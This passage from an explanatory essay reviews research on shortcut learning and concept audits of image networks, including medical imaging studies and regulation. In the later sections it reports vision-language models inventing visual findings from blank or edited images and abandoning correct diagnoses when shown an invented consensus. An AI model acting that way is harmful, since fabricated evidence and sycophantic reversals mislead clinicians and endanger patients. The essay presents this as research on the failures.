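Mummadi and colleagues then took a network trained only on ordinary photographs and adjusted just the scale and offset of its activations in the normalisation layers. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on blurred photographs and from 67% to 81% on photographs with simulated frost. They tuned these values on the same kind of corruption they tested on, so the method is not a practical defence. The gains do suggest that the network already computed patterns that survive blur and frost but gave them little weight.

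### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the same situation with irrelevant backgrounds. They trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. The network was 73.8% accurate on its worst group, but 93.7% accurate when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey.

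A network trained on images whose background always matched the bird scored 38.4% on its worst group with the backgrounds present and 94% without them. A network trained on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The shortcut-reliant networks could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, but the background often influenced their predictions more than the bird did.

The logit for class *k* is *w_k · z + b_k*. To repair the network, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the activations *z* and replaced the weights *w_k* and constants *b_k* with new ones fitted on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Suppose that, for a landbird over water, the bird contributes −2 towards "waterbird" and the water contributes +3. The total is +1, so the network answers "waterbird". If retraining cuts the water's contribution to +0.75, the total becomes −1.25 and the network answers correctly, although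 it detects the same features as before.

| Task | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

In the hair-colour task, blond men made up 1% of the training images. Retraining did about as well as a leading method that needs group labels for the entire training set. That method scored 91.4% and 88.9% on the worst groups.

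These results support premise 4 for irrelevant concepts, since reducing the weight on them removed most of the failures. They also weaken a common reading of the premise, because a network that relies on the background may already have learned nearly everything it needs to identify the bird itself, and a simple adjustment may be enough to make it rely on the bird instead.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always work. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck below. When the digit always matched the label, the network didn't learn the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to distinguish them. A new last layer could recover the relevant concept when the correlation was 99%, or when easier objects such as coats or dresses replaced the vehicles. Simplicity bias thus does the most damage when the shortcut always matches the label and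 is much easier to learn than the relevant concept. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard relevant attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on activations from all layers and improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

Reliance on texture was also harder to correct than reliance on backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet50 on repainted photographs, its shape bias rose from 21% to 34%, but its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1% on ordinary photographs and from 39.8% to 36.7% on corrupted ones. Retraining on a mix of repainted and ordinary photographs avoided most of the loss and raised accuracy on corrupted images slightly, from 39.8% to 40.7%. Another ResNet50, fully trained on both kinds of image and then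 on ordinary ones again, scored 42.3% on corrupted images with a shape bias of only 20.5%, which is another case of robustness without shape bias.

Retraining also requires the right images. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when its images were better balanced than the original ones. The experiments didn't support their expectation that the two-stage procedure itself would favour a fairer classifier. Some methods avoid group labels by giving extra weight to images that the network gets wrong, but Hill and colleagues argue that these methods work by balancing the groups indirectly. If nobody suspects a cue and the network makes few mistakes that would reveal it,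 there is little basis for balancing the groups.

### Training networks to give better explanations

Explanation-guided learning tries to prevent shortcuts by correcting the explanation during training. People mark the relevant part of each image, and the training penalises the network when its explanation highlights something else:

total loss = classification loss + λ × guidance loss

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether networks with better-looking explanations also behave differently. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background matched to the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. They made the shortcut match the label 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, compared with 10% by chance for ten classes, and trained a ResNet18 and a vision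 transformer on each version.

Without guidance, stronger correlations raised accuracy on test images with the same correlation and lowered it on test images with a random shortcut. The ResNet18 relied especially heavily on the coloured square. It did better on images showing only the square than on images showing only the clothing, even when the square matched the clothing in just half of the training images.

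Dembinsky and colleagues compared two ways of guiding a network, by constraining its explanation heatmaps and by changing its training images. On average, penalising heatmaps that extended outside the clothing, or matching them to its outline, raised the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points but raised accuracy with a random shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network rely more on the clothing, but improved the heatmaps less. These extra images helped most with squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which a mask can remove, and less with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

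The explanations could become less faithful as the network improved. With a background that matched 95% of the time, training on the isolated clothing raised accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, but all six explanation methods got worse at ranking the pixels that affected the output. A heatmap that highlights a shortcut looks bad, but it may accurately show that the network relies on that shortcut.

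The explanations were heatmaps rather than concept scores, and the images were artificial. Dembinsky and colleagues also chose λ by accuracy on the random-shortcut test images, so the reported gains are probably slightly too high, and the 1.6-point gain from explanation-based guidance looks even weaker. Using explanations as a training target is also likely to make them less useful as evidence.

### Predicting mistakes from concepts

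A correct concept explanation should predict a network's mistakes. If the network associates an object with the wrong class, adding that object to an image should sometimes make the network predict that class. Several experiments have tested explanations this way.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons in a scene classifier with logical combinations of concepts, such as "water, but not blue". The researchers picked neurons with odd combinations, edited photographs to match those combinations, and changed the network's answer as predicted. Some edits also fooled three other networks, which suggests a bias in the shared training data. Other edits worked only on the original network. But the researchers selected these examples, and the paper gives no success rate.

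*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) used text descriptions of CLIP's neurons to predict which added objects would make CLIP mistake one class for another. It tested five pairs of classes, with 100 generated images per pair. CLIP made the predicted mistake on 5 to 23 of the 100 images, depending on the pair. Using descriptions of randomly chosen neurons instead caused the mistake on about one image or none, and the best alternative method caused it on at most about six. For two pairs, the method's lead over the best alternative was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

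So the descriptions contained information about what misleads CLIP, but CLIP did not make the predicted mistake on at least three quarters of the images. In some of those cases, the image generator may have left out an object. The more likely reason for most of them is that the object actually in the picture influenced CLIP more than the misleading one did.

Pasting one image into another causes a chosen mistake much more often when the classes involved are similar. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) searched automatically for natural images that would have this effect when pasted into a photograph. Between classes that the network already tended to confuse, 6.9% of 50,000 candidates caused the mistake at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from pictures of the target class itself. Between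 clothing and traffic objects, only 1 candidate in 1,000 worked that often. The search used the network's activations, and people described the results afterwards, so this tests how common such weaknesses are more than whether a stated explanation is right.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports a milder check that doesn't depend on the network making a mistake. The check joins example images of a class's six named concepts into one picture and tests whether the network assigns the picture to that class. It failed for 437 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The joined pictures are arranged unnaturally, so some of the explanations may be better than this result implies, but explanations that fail this often are a poor basis for predicting how the network will behave.

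### When a shallow decision leads to a failure

The evidence for premise 4 is strongest for reliance on irrelevant concepts. Relying on few concepts is a poor predictor of failure, since ResNet50 and DeiT-S needed almost the same number of patches but performed very differently when half the image was missing. The effect of relying on simple concepts depends on the kind of failure. None of the interventions here changed only a network's use of arrangement, so whether ignoring arrangement causes failures remains largely untested.

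Even an irrelevant concept causes a mistake only if it favors the wrong class and outweighs the relevant evidence. A shortcut is harmless on average, and often useful, as long as it stays correlated with the label. Retraining lowered the Waterbirds network's average accuracy by about four points because the background had been helping it classify images. The networks studied by Stojnić and colleagues also benefited from compression traces until the compression changed.

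A rough calculation shows how far the correlation has to weaken. Suppose one network is 99% accurate when the background matches the bird and 75% accurate when it doesn't, while a retrained network is 94% accurate either way. If a share *m* of the images is mismatched, the averages are equal when

99 − 24m = 94

which gives *m* of about 21%. With 5% mismatched, as in the Waterbirds training images, the shortcut network is ahead by almost four points. With half mismatched, it is behind by seven.

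A network with high average accuracy can still do serious harm. The hair-colour network was 95.3% accurate overall but wrong more than half the time on its worst group, even though conditions had not changed. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is in the group and how a mistake would affect them. A correlation that holds in 99% of ordinary photographs also offers no protection against an attacker who can add or remove the cue.

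## High-stakes use: medical imaging and the evidence needed before deployment

Developers often train a medical network on images from a few hospitals, and other hospitals then use it with different machines and patients. A mistake can delay a cancer diagnosis or lead to needless surgery. Some researchers have audited medical networks to find which concepts they rely on. Others have measured how patients fare when doctors use a network, without examining how it reaches its answers.

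### Audits of retinas, lungs and skin

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if untreated. The network sorts photographs of the retina into five levels, from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). Doctors grade by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment, and different signs matter at different levels. At level 4, the TCAV scores matched the doctors' criteria. At level 1, they matched only partly, because a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also got a high score. This is consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2.

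The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like the network to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues didn't report making this change and recounting the errors, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Aneurysms are a real sign of the disease, and the network's apparent mistake was to give them too much weight in mild cases, so this isn't evidence of shallow reasoning in any of the four senses.

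Early COVID-19 detectors had much cruder problems. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published studies. They used 408 chest radiographs of patients with COVID-19, taken from scientific papers and websites, and about 112,000 of patients without it, all from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Spanish hospitals.

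Heatmaps highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, which looked different in the two sources. To test their effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a radiograph with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. When they swapped random patches of the same size, at most 4 in 1,000 swaps had as large an effect.

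Testing at another hospital exposed the problem in this case, but such a test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as at the original ones, so if more men than women had the disease in both places, a network could gain accuracy in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. That follows if shortcuts explain the entire loss at the new hospitals and some of the remaining performance, but they didn't measure how much shortcuts contributed to the remaining performance.

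Using radiographs from a single region didn't solve the problem either. Networks trained only on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative cases came from two separate collections, also did badly on images from elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. A "detective" is a network that detects one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If it can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found both cues in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive Spanish radiographs, so a collection can apparently pass such a check and still create a shortcut when combined with another.

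In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers, including two phone apps, and found that they used both relevant and irrelevant concepts. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to alter photographs until the classifier's answer changed, which produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each lesion. Two dermatologists examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, and noted the differences.

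The most common difference for all five classifiers was how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion, and some responded to a blue-white veil, a known sign of melanoma. But they also used the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots and pinkness. The researchers confirmed the effect of pinkness by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs. A pinker tint made one academic classifier more likely to classify a lesion as benign and one of the apps more likely to classify it as malignant. A different lamp or camera could have the same effect, and medical networks often rely on colour.

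Some of these background cues may be relevant, since brown spots can reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. It is more worrying that the classifiers tended to treat darker surrounding skin as a sign of cancer, especially one classifier trained only on images of light skin. The audit couldn't separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting, but relying on either could cause more false alarms for people with dark skin.

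The audit also shows that using the right concepts doesn't guarantee accuracy. The app that best matched the dermatologists on which version looked malignant was less accurate than some of the others. All five classifiers did poorly on the one test set known to share no images with their training data.

This kind of audit can find only what experts can see and describe. Experts miss some cues. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applies a similar method to networks that can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Audits can partly make up for what experts miss by testing recorded attributes, as ICON did with the dates of brain scans.

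### A trial of AI-supported breast screening

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, measured whether patients were better or worse off, which none of these audits did. It assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

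Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

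An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate of interval cancers with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count the new procedure as no worse if the confidence interval stayed below 1.20, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the confidence interval also allows for an 18% increase. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported screening doesn't miss many more cancers than the standard procedure, but not that it misses fewer.

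The difference in sensitivity comes mostly from additional cancers found at screening. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without it, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been too slow-growing to cause harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. However, there were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, 75 compared with 89, though Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively. The procedure also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to earlier results in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

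The trial supports these conclusions whether or not anyone knows which concepts the software used. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average, so the results reflect the whole procedure, including the software, the scoring rule and the radiologists. If the software relied on a shortcut, the results already include any harm that did to these women. Durán thinks this kind of outside evidence can justify trusting an algorithm.

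However, the result applies only to what the trial tested. The software was version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. A later version could have different weaknesses, and so could the same version with a scanner that the trial didn't include. The women were Swedish, with a median age of about 54. The trial compared the software with reading by two radiologists, so it doesn't show how the software would compare where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The trial also doesn't support using the software without radiologists.

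Even a trial this large can miss a failure in a small group. If 2% of the women had some unusual feature, we would expect one or two interval cancers among the women with that feature who were screened with AI. If the software doubled that number, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance.

### Removing the image

A trial of mammography software is not evidence about general vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. These models can sometimes get the answer from the wording of the question, a shortcut that an ordinary classifier lacks. Researchers test for this by asking the questions without the image.

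Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with diagnostic questions from two medical journals. Clinicians agreed that 175 of the questions were impossible to answer without the image. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images with blank ones in 60 questions from an Italian medical exam. In both tests, random guessing would score 20%.

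| Questions | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 journal questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| | GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |
| 60 Italian exam questions | GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |

Felizzi and colleagues take GPT-4o's large drop as a sign that it depends more on the image. But they note that it often refused to answer when the image was missing, as it did in the other test. A refusal is useful because it shows that the model detected the missing image, but it doesn't show how well the model interprets an image when it has one.

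In the journal questions, many of the clues were in the wrong answers. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong answers with irrelevant options from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to 20% without the image, which is chance level, and rose to 90.9% with it.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, across three medical and three general benchmarks. This measure exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5 scored 37.7% on the journal questions without images, which is 57% of its score with them. After subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both scores, that share falls to 38%. Still, a model can do well on some benchmarks using the text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about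 chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it scored higher than leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### Swapping the image and erasing the lesion

Removing the image shows how much the question gives away, but a model might still read the image when it has one. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) therefore also tests models with a similar but wrong image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, swapped whole radiographs, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In one swap, the new patient had the opposite label for the finding in question, so a correct answer should change. In the other, the label was the same, so the answer should stay the same. Their measure is the difference:

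image use = share of correct answers that change with the opposite label − share that change with the same label

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers in the first case and 25.7% in the second, a difference of 22.7 points. The difference was about 30 points for Gemma-4-26B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B. All three used the image but kept about half of their correct answers when those answers should have changed. The difference was close to zero for Mistral-Small-4-119B. LLaVA-Med-7B, another medical model, answered "yes" to every question. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

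Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 journal questions so that one of the wrong answers became correct. GPT-5 chose the correct answer 83.3% of the time with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. They call this behavior brittle, though some of the new images may have been harder to read. Because the text hadn't changed, the result also shows that the image determined many of GPT-5's answers.

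Swapping a whole radiograph changes the patient and the surroundings as well as the disease. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed much less. They used software to fill in 219 lesions, such as polyps and tumours, with plausible tissue. As a control, they filled in a region of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. They then calculated

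evidence sensitivity gap = P(finding denied | lesion erased) − P(finding denied | control edit)

"Denied" means the model answered "absent" or referred the case to someone else. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer or one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing.

The nine commercial models were GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They were correct on 83% to 89% of the images that contained a lesion. After the lesion was gone, they still reported it in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of images. Gemini 4 Argon also had the largest gap, 0.47.

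When Gurram and colleagues gave these models a plain grey image, all nine asked for a better one instead of answering from the question alone, and none reported a lesion. That is much better than the behaviour in *Mirage*, but the instructions explicitly allowed the models to ask for a better image, so it's unclear how much the models themselves had improved.

Some of the erased lesions were also still visible. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, each judging images from their own specialty, accepted only 20 of 36 erasures as free of the finding. The commercial models still reported the finding on those 20 images 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), compared with 65% on the other 16. Incomplete erasure explains part of the result but probably not all of it. The models may also respond to the surroundings, such as an instrument next to a polyp, which would be shallow in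 the sense of relying on irrelevant concepts. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 such images and one specialist judged each.

### Whether the written reasoning used the image

Vision-language models can write out reasons for their answers, but a concept audit is still needed because several tests show that these reasons can be invented. Given a blank image instead of a heart tracing, GPT-5-mini described a slow rhythm with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and reached the correct diagnosis. Felizzi and colleagues found invented visual details from all four models they tested. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans and photographs they hadn't supplied, 200 times for each of five types of image. Its answers were heavily skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

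However, the reasoning does depend partly on the image. *OpenMedReason* (2026) scored the written reasoning of five models against a checklist for each case. With blank images, accuracy fell by about 25%, while reasoning scores fell by 30% to 51%. Scores for perceiving the image and connecting it to the answer fell most, and scores for general medical knowledge fell least. These results are compatible with the invented descriptions, which can sound convincing without matching the real image. To catch the mismatch, a reader has to know what the image shows without relying on the model's description.

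A model's confidence is no better as a guide to whether its answer depends on the relevant part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models weren't more confident when a correct answer depended on the region radiologists had marked. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested whether diagnoses made from blank images were easier to overturn. Expressing doubt without giving a reason changed 62.5% of answers made with the real image and 51.8% of those made with a blank one. Inventing a consensus against the answer changed 94.4% of answers with the real image and 98.1% with a blank one. Nearly all the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

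### What regulators ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets manufacturers describe future software changes in advance, along with how they will test the changes and what risks the changes carry (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan can still require a new submission.

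According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a broader draft from January 2025 covers how to design, develop, deploy and maintain an AI-enabled device, as well as what to include in an application. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list", a lower-priority list of planned guidance. FDA guidance isn't binding, so neither document makes interpretability a legal requirement for approval.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their lifecycle. Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors, and protect it against attacks such as deliberately altered inputs. Felizzi and colleagues describe medical vision-language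 models as high-risk under the Act, but a general chatbot not marketed for diagnosis may not count as a medical device.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028, so manufacturers need to check the current text for the date that applies.

Article 15 covers both dangers in premise 4, changed conditions and attacks, but its requirements concern performance rather than the number or complexity of the concepts a network uses. A network that relies on one simple concept could therefore meet requirements that a network relying on hundreds fails.

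### What an audit adds to testing

A concept audit is most useful for deciding what to test, because a hospital can't test every combination of scanner, lighting and patient. The skin-lesion audit gives good reasons to report accuracy separately for different cameras, lighting conditions and skin tones. DeGrave and colleagues advise regulators to check such groups and to make sure that the test images resemble those the device will be used on.

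An audit can also suggest what to monitor after deployment. If a COVID-19 detector relies on side markers, the hospital should check the detector's results whenever the markers change. Developers can sometimes fix the problem before deployment by retraining the last layer on better-balanced images.

Swapping the side markers showed that they could have an enormous effect on the predicted odds, but an audit doesn't measure how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis. Researchers need reliably diagnosed images from other hospitals to estimate that, and a trial or careful follow-up to learn whether the errors harm patients. Monitoring is also necessary because scanners, patients and software change after the trial ends.

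Good audit results can also be misleading, especially when a model has been trained on the same kind of test. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions. In their main test, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, far fewer than the commercial models, and was still correct on 84.9% of images with a lesion. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in the frame. It did no better on these than the model they had started from, a weakness the erased-lesion test had not revealed. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a hospital whose images it hadn't trained on.

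### Whether to require interpretable models

Some researchers want more than audits. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, partly because a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that are interpretable by design, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary.

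There is evidence that added explanations can mislead people. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions and asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. They answered correctly only 52% of the time, when chance was 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

A concept bottleneck model is one way to build the explanation into an image network. It first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only those predictions to choose the answer:

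image → concepts → diagnosis

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes a classifier of this general kind. Dermatologists labelled the visible characteristics of moles and melanomas, and the classifier learned to predict them. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma characteristics, much like a checklist that doctors already use. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it has an intermediate step that a doctor can correct. For example, if it detects an atypical pigment network and a blue-white veil, a doctor who sees that the veil is only a reflection can reject it, leaving one characteristic, which is too few for a melanoma diagnosis.

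However, the reasoning is transparent only from the concepts onwards. An ordinary image network still has to detect the blue-white veil, and it could do so from the colour cast of a particular camera. If the network outputs a precise number for each concept, the final step may also use small differences in those numbers that are unrelated to the named concept, as Schmalwasser and colleagues' test with random directions suggests. A fixed rule that counts yes-or-no answers passes on much less of this hidden information, but it also discards how strongly each characteristic is present.

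The list of concepts also limits the model. Experts have to label many images, and the model can't use a sign that isn't on the list, even if it would help patients. Kim and colleagues point out that switching to an interpretable model can be costly for people who already have one that works well. If regulators had required software whose every step a doctor could follow, they might have excluded the system tested in MASAI, which reduced radiologists' work without a clear increase in missed cancers.

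The case for an interpretable model is stronger when such evidence is missing, for example when a disease is too rare for a large trial or a hospital has just changed its scanners. A doctor who can check each concept may then catch mistakes that earlier tests didn't cover. But this works only if the doctor can see the concept in the image and has time to check it. The first stage of a concept bottleneck also still needs testing on images from other hospitals.
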